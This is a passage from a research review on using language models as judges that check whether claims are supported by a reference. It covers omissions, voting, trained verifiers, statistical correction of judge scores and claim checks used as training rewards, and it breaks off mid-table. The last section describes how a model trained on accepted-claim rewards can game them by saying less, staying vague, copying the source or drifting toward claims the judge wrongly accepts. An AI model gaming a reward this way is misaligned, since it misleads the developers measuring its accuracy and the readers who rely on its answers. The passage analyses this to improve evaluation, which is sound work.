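The highest scores may not be the most accurate, for two reasons. First, the study compares the scores only with each other, not with human labels. Second, the prompt tells the judge to answer "based on the given reference document and context", and the context is a version of the sentence under test. A judge that follows this literally could accept a false claim because the chatbot's sentence states it. When the judge received this context along with the short claims, 16.5% of verdicts changed from false to true and only 0.5% from true to false. The judge would produce this pattern if the context helped it understand pronouns, but also if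 it treated the context as evidence.

### Leaving the sentence whole

*ContextCheck* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks whole sentences without splitting or rewriting them. Its judge, a trained verifier with 8 billion parameters, receives each sentence along with the ones before it. In the paper's example, an answer introduces two phones, the Stellar Pro and the Orbit Lite, and recommends "the former" for photography. The next sentence is "Its body is made of titanium." The specifications list a titanium body for the Stellar Pro and an aluminium one for the Orbit Lite, so the verdict depends on which phone "its" refers to. The judge can identify the phone from the earlier sentences and then check the specifications.

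ContextCheck reached a macro F1 of 92.2 on context-dependent sentences from summaries of council meetings. The best other model of similar size scored 79.7, and GPT-4.1 scored 89.9.

The earlier sentences explain only part of this lead. A version of ContextCheck trained and tested without them still scored 88.6. Yin and colleagues also used GPT-5 to rewrite the test sentences to make sense alone. This should have helped the rival judges a lot if unclear references were their main problem, but four rivals' scores changed by 3 points or less, and three of those scores fell. The training data is a more likely explanation. ContextCheck was trained partly on summaries like those in the test, and the three language models that labelled those summaries also helped to label the test. On 14 ordinary test sets, it led the next-best small judge by less than half a point.

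### Questions that smuggle in assumptions

Some systems turn a claim into questions instead of shorter claims, and a question can presuppose what needs checking. For the claim that the flood destroyed the Harrow Bridge, a system might ask, "When did the flood destroy the bridge?" A judge could find the date of the flood and accept the claim without checking whether the flood destroyed the bridge.

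Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025), in *If We May De-Presuppose*, give the example claim "A Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928". The question "Which Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928?" assumes there were Oscars that year, but the first ceremony was in 1929. Their system first asks whether there was an Oscar in 1928, then whether a Bollywood film won it, and only then which film.

Roy Dipta and Ferraro tested this with three prompts on each of three sets of claims, two from biomedicine and one from Wikipedia. Giving the judge ordinary questions raised balanced accuracy in all nine combinations, by 0.5 to 5.7 points. Removing the assumptions from the questions then improved six results by 1 point or less, left one unchanged, and lowered two, one of them by 1.8 points. They describe the benefit as consistent, but these results show that most of it came from asking questions at all. They didn't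 check by hand whether the rewritten questions were free of assumptions.

### When the search misses the passage

If the judge receives the wrong passage, it should reject the claim, because that passage doesn't support it. The system then reports "unsupported", the same verdict it would give if the reference contained no support. In Metropolitansky and Larson's experiments, a claim also counted as unsupported if the search returned no results.

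If the search occasionally misses the right passage, many of the system's rejections can be wrong. Suppose a reference supports 90 out of 100 claims, and the search misses the right passage for 9 of those 90. A judge that makes no mistakes will still reject those 9 along with the 10 unsupported claims, so nearly half of the rejections will be wrong.

Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison of short and full claims gives some idea of how often searches miss evidence. For 5.3% to 6.5% of claims, the search for the full version found no adequate support, although the search for the short version had found evidence that supported both. Adding context can therefore make a claim clearer to the judge but harder to search for. The true miss rate is probably higher, since this comparison can't detect cases where both searches failed.

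Tests that supply the right document hide this problem. Each biography in *DNDSCORE* came with the correct Wikipedia page, and the researchers expect more confusion in systems that have to find their own sources.

### What the check cannot see

The verify-claim check tests only the statements in a text, so it can't detect omissions. A medical note that omits a patient's penicillin allergy can score 100% if every statement in it is correct.

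Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied this problem in the kind of notes that AI "scribes" write from recorded consultations. In three earlier human audits, omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of the errors in such notes.

To measure how well judges detect omissions, the researchers needed notes with known gaps. They couldn't simply use notes written by clinicians as a standard, because all 98 that they examined differed in some important way from the transcript. Instead, they built their own test:

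1. Language models listed the facts in each transcript, and other models checked the list.
2. The researchers used the list to correct the clinician's note, which gave them a clean version.
3. They removed the main statement of one fact from a copy of the clean note. Models then checked the removal and whether the note still read naturally.
4. For comparison, they used other copies with a statement added or altered.

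Removing a fact completely was difficult because notes state the same fact more than once. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed the checks. The finished set has 298 notes with an omission and 202 with an addition or alteration.

The researchers tried eight versions of a judge based on a GPT model. Some checked only whether the transcript supported the note, and others also looked for missing information. Each judge scored a flawed note and its clean version separately. Guessing would give the flawed note the lower score half the time. The eight judges did so for 79% to 94% of the additions and alterations, but only 50% to 63% of the omissions, counting ties as half.

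In practice, a judge has no clean version to compare the note with. Two of the judges that gave a yes-or-no answer on whether information was missing flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the clean ones. Taking several votes, rewording the prompt and optimising it with a program didn't produce a usable detector.

Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether the note contained each one. This is a verify-claim check with the roles reversed: the claims come from the transcript, and the note is the reference. Katranidis and Barany used a similar arrangement to measure how complete an answer was. Fox and colleagues tested two versions:

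| Method | Notes with an omission that it flags | Clean notes that it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge with few false alarms | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Series of model calls that returns a verdict on each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists the facts and then checks them | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Giving a judge the list helped, but asking for separate verdicts on each fact helped more. In a smaller test, giving an ordinary judge the list but asking for one overall score raised its success in comparing paired notes from 57.0% to 63.4%. With separate verdicts, the success rate was 78.6%.

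The method with separate verdicts resembles the way the researchers built the test, and this could have given it an advantage. But a simpler fact-by-fact method with different prompts did about as well on the same pairs. The researchers also chose the rules for flagging a note after seeing some of the results. The single prompt needed a new threshold before it worked on notes from real products.

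Both methods still missed most omissions. They did worst when the main statement of a fact was gone but the note still mentioned the fact elsewhere. The single prompt flagged 4 of these 57 notes, and the rule based on separate verdicts flagged none. Whether these are failures is debatable. If a note no longer records a finding under "examination" but mentions it under "impression", a judge that answers "present" is correct, though a doctor who reads only the examination section will miss the finding.

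The result also depends on which facts a note ought to contain. The method with separate verdicts flagged a note only if a fact graded as critical was missing. When less important facts also counted, it caught 59.0% of the omissions but also flagged 35.7% of the clean notes, because good notes often leave out minor details.

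## Which changes to the procedure reduce errors?

In tests, judges made fewer errors when researchers added solved examples to the prompt, asked the same question several times, or trained them on harder claims. Most gains were a few percentage points. Using a larger model or dividing the work among several roles sometimes made the verdicts worse. Few studies report the two kinds of error separately, so it is often unclear whether a change reduced false negatives, false positives or both.

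### Votes, roles and larger models

If two systems search for their own evidence, one may score higher only because it found better passages, not because it is the better judge. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, removed this problem by giving every design the same passages for each claim and allowing no searches. This is the group that traced errors through a fact-checking system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*

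They used 300 claims from AVeriTeC, of which 105 were supported, 105 were refuted, 45 had too little evidence and 45 had conflicting evidence. For most claims, the judge received eight passages, which mixed the annotators' evidence with items on similar topics from other claims. The study compared four designs:

- A single judge reads the passages once and gives a verdict.
- In a vote of five, the same judge reads the passages five times, in a different order each time, and the most common verdict wins.
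- In a "Tribunal", two model roles propose quotations for or against the claim, and a program checks that each quotation is in the passages. An auditor model then decides what each quotation establishes, without seeing which side it was meant to help. The program turns the accepted findings into a verdict, or gives no verdict if there are none.
- In the combined design, the Tribunal's verdict replaces the single judge's whenever the Tribunal reaches one.

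| Design | Correct verdicts (of 300) | Supported claims accepted (of 105) | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge, Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 72 | 3,754 | 46 |
| Single judge, Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 44 | 3,824 | 123 |
| Single judge, Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 44 | 3,909 | 59 |
| Single judge, Nemotron 3.5 30B | 99 | 19 | 3,585 | 18 |
| Vote of five, Qwen 3.5 9B | 196 | 74 | 18,678 | 192 |
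| Tribunal, Qwen 3.5 9B | 164 | 69 | 17,244 | 111 |
| Judge and Tribunal combined, Qwen 3.5 9B | 195 | not reported | about 21,000 | 157 |

Voting doesn't reliably reduce errors. In one test, a vote over five verdicts scored 3.3 percentage points higher than a single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 6.7) and used about five times as many tokens. In an earlier test by the same group, where the evidence came from a search, a vote over eight verdicts got 48 of 100 claims right and a single judge got 50.

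The vote would probably help a verify-claim check even less, because it seems mainly to have changed "not enough information" to "refuted", and a verify-claim check treats both as false. Most of the vote's extra correct verdicts were on refuted claims, and the number of wrong verdicts other than "not enough information" was 50 for the single judge and 49 for the vote. False negatives fell only from 33 to 31.

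The 27B judge scored 10 points below the 9B judge (interval 4.7 to 15.3). It made fewer wrong decisions when it did decide (28 compared with 50), but it failed to accept 61 of the 105 supported claims, compared with 33 for the smaller model. One claim was that two men, identified by name, had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The passage described the attack and the jail terms but did not name the men. The 9B judge accepted the claim, and the 27B judge returned "not enough information".

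The prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, so the larger model arguably followed it better, but it lost a point because the annotators had been more lenient. Pavlíček and colleagues also developed the prompt with the 9B model, turned off reasoning and used compressed versions of all the models. Their result shows that switching to a larger model can add false negatives, but not that larger models are worse judges in general.

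The Tribunal scored 7.3 points below the single judge because it gave no verdict on 132 claims, 63 of which the single judge got right. The combined design gained 3.0 points (interval 0 to 6.0), about as much as voting did with a similar number of tokens. Changing the auditor model affected the Tribunal's verdicts more than changing the models that proposed quotations, but neither a larger auditor nor one from another company made the Tribunal's verdicts more reliable.

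The researchers also tested the judges with the annotators' evidence removed, leaving only passages written for other claims. The 9B judge still labelled 11 of the 300 claims supported, and the 27B judge labelled 7. Some of those passages may have been relevant by chance, but a developer can use the same test to measure how often a judge accepts claims without evidence.

### Reading the reference like an exam text

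Students who take true-or-false reading tests often look first for what the text states and only then for what it implies. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies*, put this strategy into a prompt. A model first splits the claim into single facts. The judge then asks four questions about each fact, in this order:

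1. Does the reference mention the subject and the object?
2. Does it explicitly support the way the fact describes them?
3. Does it explicitly support the relation between them?
4. Can the judge infer anything that is still unconfirmed?

The judge rejects a fact if the reference contradicts it, but leaves a detail that is only unstated for the fourth question. In one example, the text says that ice can turn into water and water into vapour, "and vice versa", and the claim is that vapour can turn into ice. The text never states this, but it follows from reversing the two changes. The claim that the Harrow Bridge reopened in 1970 would pass in the same way.

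The fourth question should reduce false negatives from judges that accept only what the text states. It could also add false positives, because the prompt doesn't define what "can be inferred" covers. For example, a judge might also accept the claim that the flood damaged the bridge.

To see what each part of the method added, Ye and colleagues removed the splitting, the four questions, or both. They tested two sizes of Qwen3 on LLM-AggreFact and on FacTax, a collection of news and dialogue summaries. These are the balanced accuracy scores:

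| Method | LLM-AggreFact, 4B | LLM-AggreFact, 30B | FacTax, 4B | FacTax, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting and four questions | 75.6 | 76.3 | 73.0 | 78.0 |
| Four questions only | 74.6 | 76.0 | 72.3 | 76.2 |
| Splitting only | 73.1 | 75.9 | 71.6 | 76.5 |
| Neither | 72.1 | 74.7 | 69.4 | 74.8 |

Adding the four questions to the splitting raised scores by 0.4 to 2.5 points. When ChatGPT and Gemini reworded the questions, the 30B model's score changed by up to 1.4 points, so the smallest gains could come from the wording. The study doesn't report the two error rates separately, but it found that the judge was sometimes too strict about small differences in wording, so some false negatives remain.

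Removing the fourth question and telling the 30B model not to infer anything lowered its score on LLM-AggreFact by only 0.4 points. This fits Rao and Callison-Burch's conclusion that most claims in that benchmark need little inference. The loss may be larger for claims that need more.

Longer reasoning didn't help on these benchmarks. The version of the 30B model that reasons at length used more than five times as many tokens on LLM-AggreFact and scored 74.5 instead of 76.3. But Lee and colleagues found that a reasoning version of Qwen3 30B was much better at following a reference that contradicted what the model had learned. Long reasoning may be worth the extra tokens when the reference is likely to conflict with the model's knowledge.

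### Comparing prompt styles

Serafeimidi's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Explainable Fact-Checking with Large Language Models* (2025), identified seven common styles of fact-checking prompt. It tested six of them and two new variants on GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the seventh, a debate between several models, because it was impractical to run. The tests used 150 claims from HoVer and 350 numerical claims that PolitiFact had checked.

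On HoVer, both models were most accurate when the prompt included solved examples, with GPT-4o-mini scoring 65.3% and Llama 63.3%. Seo and colleagues also found gains from including examples. On the PolitiFact claims, no prompt style was best for both models. GPT-4o-mini did best (69.4%) when it first described how the evidence related to the claim, and Llama did best (58.9%) when prompted to act as an expert fact-checker. With only 150 HoVer claims, a score of 65% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so small differences between styles may be due to chance.

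A style called FOLK, which splits the claim into questions and answers them, scored lowest for both models on the PolitiFact claims. It also reduced Llama's accuracy on HoVer to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues had found that splitting tends to help weak judges, but their judges received claims that another step had already split. In the thesis, a small model had to split the claims as well as judge them, and it often followed complicated instructions incorrectly.

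Serafeimidi also tested prompts that suggest an answer by adding the sentence "This Claim is considered False". With most prompt styles, the models agreed with the wrong label on roughly 40% to 70% of PolitiFact claims. Only FOLK and the prompt with examples kept this below 30% for both models. The models would have made some of these errors without the hint, so the figures overstate its effect. An automatic grader still gave the explanations high scores, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that a verdict is right.

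A hint that a claim is false can make the model reject supported claims, and a hint that it is supported can make the model accept unsupported ones. A second judge therefore shouldn't see the first judge's verdict.

### Training a model to ask better questions

Splitting a claim into questions can reduce accuracy, but the questions and answers let a reviewer see what the judge checked. In *DECOMPOSERL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) tried to keep this benefit without losing accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 83.7% balanced accuracy across nine test sets when it gave a verdict directly. Eight earlier question-based methods scored between 75.2% and 81.9% with the same model.

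The researchers trained the model with *reinforcement learning*: the model writes several responses to the same problem, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A response earns points for a correct verdict, the right format, a suitable number of questions and little repetition. It also earns points if another model can reach the correct verdict using only the answers to its questions, and if each question is answerable, covers one point and gets an answer faithful to the text.

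The last reward measures whether each question is necessary. Another model gives a verdict from all the answers, then again with one answer removed:

| Verdict with the answer | Verdict without it | Reward | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | 1 | The question was necessary |
| Correct | Correct | 0.5 | The question was redundant |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | The question made no difference |
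| Wrong | Correct | −1 | The question was misleading |

The whole set of questions receives the lowest reward given to any question in it, so several good questions can't make up for a misleading one. For the claim that the flood destroyed the Harrow Bridge, asking whether the bridge reopened afterward could be necessary, but asking when it was built would probably be redundant.

After training on 5,464 claims, the model scored 86.3% on the nine test sets, 2.6 points higher than with direct verdicts. Some of the training claims came from the same collections as these test sets. On CoverBench, the trained model scored 62.5%, while the untrained model scored 59.7% when it reasoned step by step. On LLM-AggreFact, the trained model scored 77.0% and the untrained model 77.2%, so the gain may not carry over to other material.

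Training without the reward for necessary questions barely changed the average on the nine test sets, but lowered the average on CoverBench and LLM-AggreFact from 69.8% to 65.0%. Roy Dipta and colleagues report only balanced accuracy, so their results don't show which kind of error the training reduced.

### Building a trained verifier

To train a small model to judge support, developers need thousands of labelled claims and references, including difficult cases. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes two ways to produce them with the help of GPT-4. One starts with a claim and writes a reference for it:

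1. A model splits a claim written by a person into single facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when a reader combines them. For the fact that the Harrow Bridge reopened in 1970, they could be "The bridge closed in 1968" and "It reopened two years after it closed".
3. GPT-4 writes a passage that includes all the sentences but does not state the conclusions. This passage supports the claim.
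4. GPT-4 writes another passage with one of the sentences left out, and checks that the remaining information no longer supports the fact. This passage does not support the claim.

The other method starts with a real document, so the references are more realistic. GPT-4 summarises each third of the document in one sentence. The developers then delete sentences from the document one at a time and check which parts of the summary the remaining text supports.

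Both methods produce pairs of very similar references with opposite labels, so a model can't learn to tell them apart by topic or shared words alone. The supported cases should teach it to combine sentences, which would reduce false negatives, and the unsupported ones should teach it to detect missing details, which would reduce false positives.

MiniCheck trained a 770-million-parameter verifier on 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 from ANLI, a collection of entailment problems chosen because earlier models had got them wrong. The verifier matched GPT-4's accuracy on LLM-AggreFact at one four-hundredth of the cost.

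*MiniCheck* assumes a single document is enough to support each claim, which may help explain why the later 7B version does poorly on CoverBench and HoVer. Seo and colleagues trained their verifier, ClearCheck, on claims that require several documents. A language model took a fact from a Wikipedia page, wrote a question about it, and found the answer on another page. For example, it went from the fact that computers can execute programs to a page that explains what a program is. After repeating this several times, it combined the facts into a claim. To make unsupported claims, the researchers removed some of the documents or changed a detail.

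Adding 25,200 of these examples to training on ANLI raised macro F1 from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench and from 75.6 to 81.0 on HoVer. Scores on LLM-AggreFact and SciFact rose by 1 point or less. A more detailed table in the same paper gives ClearCheck slightly higher scores on CoverBench and HoVer, so the exact size of these gains is uncertain.

The F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims make it possible to estimate how many errors of each kind the verifiers made on ClearFacts:

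| Verifier | Supported claims rejected (of 897) | Unsupported claims accepted (of 693) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck 7B | about 195 | about 105 |
| Same model as ClearCheck, trained only on ANLI | about 160 | about 135 |
| ClearCheck | about 145 | about 110 |

The added examples therefore reduced both kinds of error. Compared with MiniCheck, ClearCheck makes far fewer false negatives and about as many false positives.

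Writing out its reasoning made ClearCheck's errors easier to see but didn't change its accuracy. Training on reasoned answers still seems to have helped. ClearCheck was trained on both direct and reasoned answers and had a macro F1 of 83.8. A version trained only on direct answers scored 80.9, even though its training also included the multi-document examples. A version trained on both kinds of answer, but only on ANLI, scored 81.1. The improvement seems to have needed both the reasoning and the harder claims in the multi-document examples.

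Trained verifiers tend to do best on material like their training data. In tests by Roy Dipta and colleagues, MiniCheck 7B beat their model on LLM-AggreFact, 80.3% to 77.0%, but lost on the nine other test sets, 80.5% to 86.3%. Ye and colleagues trained a 0.6B model to imitate their 30B judge. After this stage, it scored 71.3% on LLM-AggreFact, but 62.1% when they left out the training examples drawn from that benchmark.

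### A recommended procedure

The procedure below is for a developer who uses a general language model as the judge. No study described here tested the whole procedure, and none directly tested the steps marked "judgement".

1. *Write down how much inference to allow (judgement).* Anyone who labels test claims should use the same rule as the judge. In the bacon case, the prompt and the annotators seem to have applied different standards, so a careful reading of the prompt counted as an error.
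2. *Add solved examples on both sides of the line.* The tests by Seo and colleagues and Serafeimidi support using examples. Choosing pairs that are close to the line is a matter of judgement, though MiniCheck's training data follows the same idea.
3. *Use three labels: supported, contradicted and not addressed (judgement).* Count the last two as false. Seo and colleagues used three labels but did not compare them with two. The main benefit is that a reviewer can see why the judge rejected a claim.
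4. *Require a quotation for each supported claim, and have a program check that it appears in the reference (judgement).* The Tribunal used this check, but nobody measured its effect separately. Let the judge quote several sentences, or it may reject claims whose support is spread out.
5. *Label a sample of claims by hand, then measure both error rates.* This step has the strongest support, because neither a model's size nor its score on another benchmark reliably predicted which judge would do best.

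The written rule for the first, third and fourth steps could look like this:

```
Label the claim "supported", "contradicted" or "not addressed".
You may use arithmetic, the calendar, definitions and ordinary
rounding. Do not add a cause, a motive or any other new fact about
the subject, even if it is likely. For "supported", copy every
sentence from the reference that the claim depends on.
```

Under this rule, the judge should accept that the Harrow Bridge reopened in 1970 and quote the sentence about its closure and reopening. It should label the damage claim "not addressed". A developer who wants to allow obvious causes would need to change both the rule and the examples.

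The quotation check catches invented quotations, but not real quotations that are irrelevant to the claim. When Pavlíček and colleagues withheld the relevant passages, the Tribunal rejected a claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, citing a genuine quotation about an unrelated prank website called React 365. A person reading the quotation would notice this at once, so some of the hand-checking should cover quotations as well as verdicts.

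The hand-labelled sample needs enough of both supported and unsupported claims. If a judge accepts 90 of 100 supported claims, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, and the same applies to the rate for unsupported claims. Where unsupported claims are rare, a random sample of 100 may contain only a handful, so the developer should look for more or write some by altering supported claims. It also helps to run some claims with the wrong reference, as Pavlíček and colleagues did, and read every "supported" verdict.

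## What happens when verdicts are turned into scores or rewards?

Researchers often report the share of claims that a judge accepts as if it were the share that the reference supports. The two can differ widely, depending on the judge's sensitivity and specificity. A model trained with the accepted share as its reward can also learn to raise that share without becoming more accurate.

### From error rates to a score

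Let p be the true share of supported claims in a text and m the share that the judge accepts. The judge accepts some claims correctly and others by mistake, so

m = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

On claims from book summaries, GPT-4.1 Mini had a sensitivity of 0.987 and a specificity of 0.177, while VeriTrail had 0.964 and 0.708. With those error rates, the same text would get quite different scores:

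| True share of supported claims | Score with GPT-4.1 Mini | Score with VeriTrail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.3% | 29.2% |
| 80% | 95.4% | 83.0% |
| 90% | 97.1% | 89.7% |
| 100% | 98.7% | 96.4% |

A writing model that raises its share of supported claims from 80% to 90% has halved its share of unsupported ones. GPT-4.1 Mini's verdicts would show a gain of less than 2 points, which is easy to mistake for noise. In general, the measured change equals the true change multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. Here J is 0.164 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 0.672 for VeriTrail.

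Scores can be too low as well as too high. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a judge overstates support when p, the true share of supported claims, is below (1 − specificity) ÷ (2 − sensitivity − specificity) and understates it when p is above that value. For VeriTrail, this crossover is at 89%, so when the true share is 90%, its score of 89.7% is close only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out.

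Errors add up faster when an answer passes only if the judge accepts every claim in it. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, all supported, and the judge accepts 95% of supported claims. If the judge's errors are independent, the answer passes only about 60% of the time.

### Correcting the score

Solving the equation for p gives

p = (m + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same formula for language model judges. For GPT-4.1 Mini's score of 95.4%, the formula gives (0.954 + 0.177 − 1) ÷ 0.164, or about 80%.

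The correction assumes that the hand labels are right, that the judge does better than chance (J is above zero), and that its error rates are the same on the labelled claims as on the new ones. The share of supported claims can differ between the two sets, which Lee and colleagues regard as the correction's main advantage over other methods.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers raise similar points. GPT-5.4 compared 65,704 pairs of comments, and its sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) were estimated from 164 hand-labelled pairs. The correction assumes that both rates are constant across all the pairs, as the paper notes.

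A low J makes the correction very sensitive to small mistakes in the error rates. GPT-4.1 Mini's specificity of 17.7% comes from only 96 unsupported claims, so the true figure could easily be 10% or 25%. At those two values, a score of 95.4% would be corrected to about 62% and 86%, respectively. VeriTrail's specificity comes from the same 96 claims and is just as uncertain, but a similar calculation corrects its score of 83.0% to between 77% and 82%.

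The formula that Lee and colleagues give for the uncertainty also shows how many claims people need to label. Suppose that the true share is 80%, that the labelled claims are a random sample, and that the judge can check as many other claims as needed. A 95% confidence interval 10 points wide then requires roughly this many labels:

| Method | Claims to label by hand |
|---|---|
| Correct GPT-4.1 Mini's score | 2,250 |
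| Correct VeriTrail's score | 235 |
| Use no judge and count the supported claims in the sample | 245 |

In this example, using GPT-4.1 Mini makes the estimate of the share worse, and using VeriTrail saves almost no labelling. Lee and colleagues found a similar result when testing seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. With the same number of labels, human votes alone gave a more precise estimate than any of the corrected judges. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 Mini was accurate enough to improve the estimate.

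Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and its score of 30% corrects to 0%, so half the interval falls below zero and is cut off. If the same judge gave a score of 70%, which corrects to 67%, their formula would require about 540 labels.

Graded scores can give more precise estimates than yes-or-no verdicts. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports confidence intervals nine times narrower with a method that uses graded scores. But that method's estimates were off by up to 14 points when the labelled sample and the test data had different shares of good answers, while the Rogan–Gladen estimates were off by less than 1 point on average.

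### Do error rates stay the same?

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested whether judges are consistent enough for their scores to be trusted. They ran five judges on LLM-AggreFact, which they divided into 14 datasets. GPT-4-turbo and MiniCheck 7B performed almost equally well on average, with balanced accuracies of 76.2% and 77.4%.

The two judges often rejected different claims, however. Godbole and Jia found that, of the claims rejected by at least one judge, both rejected less than 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets and less than 65% on 9. A developer who reads the rejected claims to learn what a writing model gets wrong could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the judge.

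Error rates also varied between datasets. On ExpertQA, a set of expert questions with long answers, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones. MiniCheck 7B had the same balanced accuracy, but its two rates were nearly the reverse of GPT-4-turbo's.

Such differences can change how much room for improvement a benchmark seems to have. On summaries of media interviews, GPT-4-turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by 12.3 points, while a small version of MiniCheck overestimated it by 11.2 points. For whole summaries, which fail if even one claim is unsupported, the errors grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points.

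Part of the reason is that all the judges relied on wording. On summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared the most word pairs with the source. They also rejected supported claims more often when the claims were heavily paraphrased. A model that copies its source may therefore score higher than an equally accurate model that writes in its own words.

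Godbole and Jia then tested the Rogan–Gladen formula, which they call "adjusted counts", on RAGTruth. They measured MiniCheck 7B's error rates on the output of one writing model and used them to correct the scores of the other five. They also tried adjusting the judge's threshold until its estimate for the first model was right. These are the average errors in the estimated share of unsupported claims, in percentage points:

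| Texts | No correction | Formula | Adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Answers to everyday questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Business descriptions | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The formula made the estimates worse on three of the four kinds of text. It did especially badly when the error rates came from the most accurate writing model, whose output contained too few unsupported claims to measure specificity well. Godbole and Jia advise against using the best model to estimate error rates. Adjusting the threshold worked better on all four kinds of text, but it requires a judge that gives a score rather than just a verdict.

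These results also depend on the benchmark's labels being correct, and Seo and colleagues later found many doubtful labels in a sample from LLM-AggreFact and other benchmarks. Wrong labels could explain some of the apparent errors in the scores, but not the low overlap between two judges on the same claims.

### Comparing two systems

Most people use these scores to find out which of two models is better. A judge that makes the same errors on both models will shrink the difference between them but won't reverse it. The comparison becomes misleading when the judge's errors differ between the models.

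Suppose a reference supports 80% of the claims from each of two models, A and B. The judge accepts 96.4% of the supported claims from both models. It rejects 70.8% of A's unsupported claims but only 50% of B's, because B's mistakes are closer to the wording of the reference. Overall, it accepts 83.0% of A's claims and 87.1% of B's. If a developer measures the judge's error rates on A's claims and uses them to correct both scores, the estimated shares of supported claims are 80.0% for A and 86.2% for B. The correction widens the gap between the models from about 4 points to 6, although the true gap is zero.

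*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that epidemiologists have long known that the bias in a comparison depends on how the errors differ between the groups, so a test's overall accuracy can't reveal it. Godbole and Jia found an example in RAGTruth's news summaries, where GPT-4-turbo overestimated the error rate by 7.3 points for small models and by 0.8 points for large ones.

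Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly the correction can go wrong. Mistral Large judged whether two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, had answered exam questions correctly. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points:

| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
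| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was slightly better, but the usual correction put it 33 points behind Qwen, with a 95% interval of −49 to −19. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Measuring the error rates separately avoided wrongly showing a clear lead for Qwen, but the resulting interval, −64 to +53, was too wide to be useful. In maths, J was more similar for the two models, but the correction still made a near-tie look like a clear win for Qwen.

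PPI++ starts from the hand labels instead of inverting the judge's errors:

estimate = share supported in the labelled sample + λ × (share accepted among all claims − share accepted in the labelled sample).

The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. If the judge's verdicts are close to random, λ is near zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the hand labels. PPI++ therefore works better with a poor judge, though its estimate for biology was still about 10 points too high. PPI++ also needs hand labels for each model, and Lee and colleagues show that methods of this type can be biased if the share of supported claims differs between the labelled sample and the rest.

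Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with confidence intervals, and drawing a weaker conclusion when J is low or differs between models. More unlabelled data can't replace these measurements. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), which studies judges that compare pairs of answers, argues that removing bias using only the judge's own comparisons relies on an assumption. Testing or avoiding that assumption requires trusted labels or a specially paired design.

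### Claim checks as rewards

Developers can also use a judge's verdicts as a reward in reinforcement learning. If the reward is only the share of accepted claims, the model can raise it in several ways that don't help readers:

- It can say less. An answer with one safe claim scores 100%, while an answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 scores 90%.
- It can be vague. "The Harrow Bridge opened in the twentieth century" is a safer guess than "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931".
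- It can copy the source, if it has one, since judges accept close wording more readily.
- It can add true statements that have nothing to do with the question.

Training can also steer the model towards claims that the judge wrongly accepts. A judge with GPT-4.1 Mini's specificity on the book claims would accept about 82% of invented claims, so the model would lose little reward by inventing more of them. The judge's error rates may also change as the model's writing changes, so comparing scores from before and after training has the same problem as comparing two models.

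Li and colleagues built a reward that compares a model's answer with a checklist of known facts and is meant to prevent the model from saying less. To make the checklist, they sampled eight answers to each question from the original model, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and kept the important claims that Wikipedia supported. A small model trained on the same verified claims estimated how likely each claim in a new answer was to be true. The reward combined this truthfulness score with recall and precision on the checklist, a general quality score, a format check and a penalty for excessive length.

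They varied the weights while training a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. The first two columns of results cover questions based on Wikipedia articles, where recall compares the number of supported claims with a target of 32. The last column covers questions from another benchmark, LongFact.

| Reward for factual accuracy | Recall | Share of claims supported | Answers preferred to the original model's |
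|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.1% | 43.5% | n/a |
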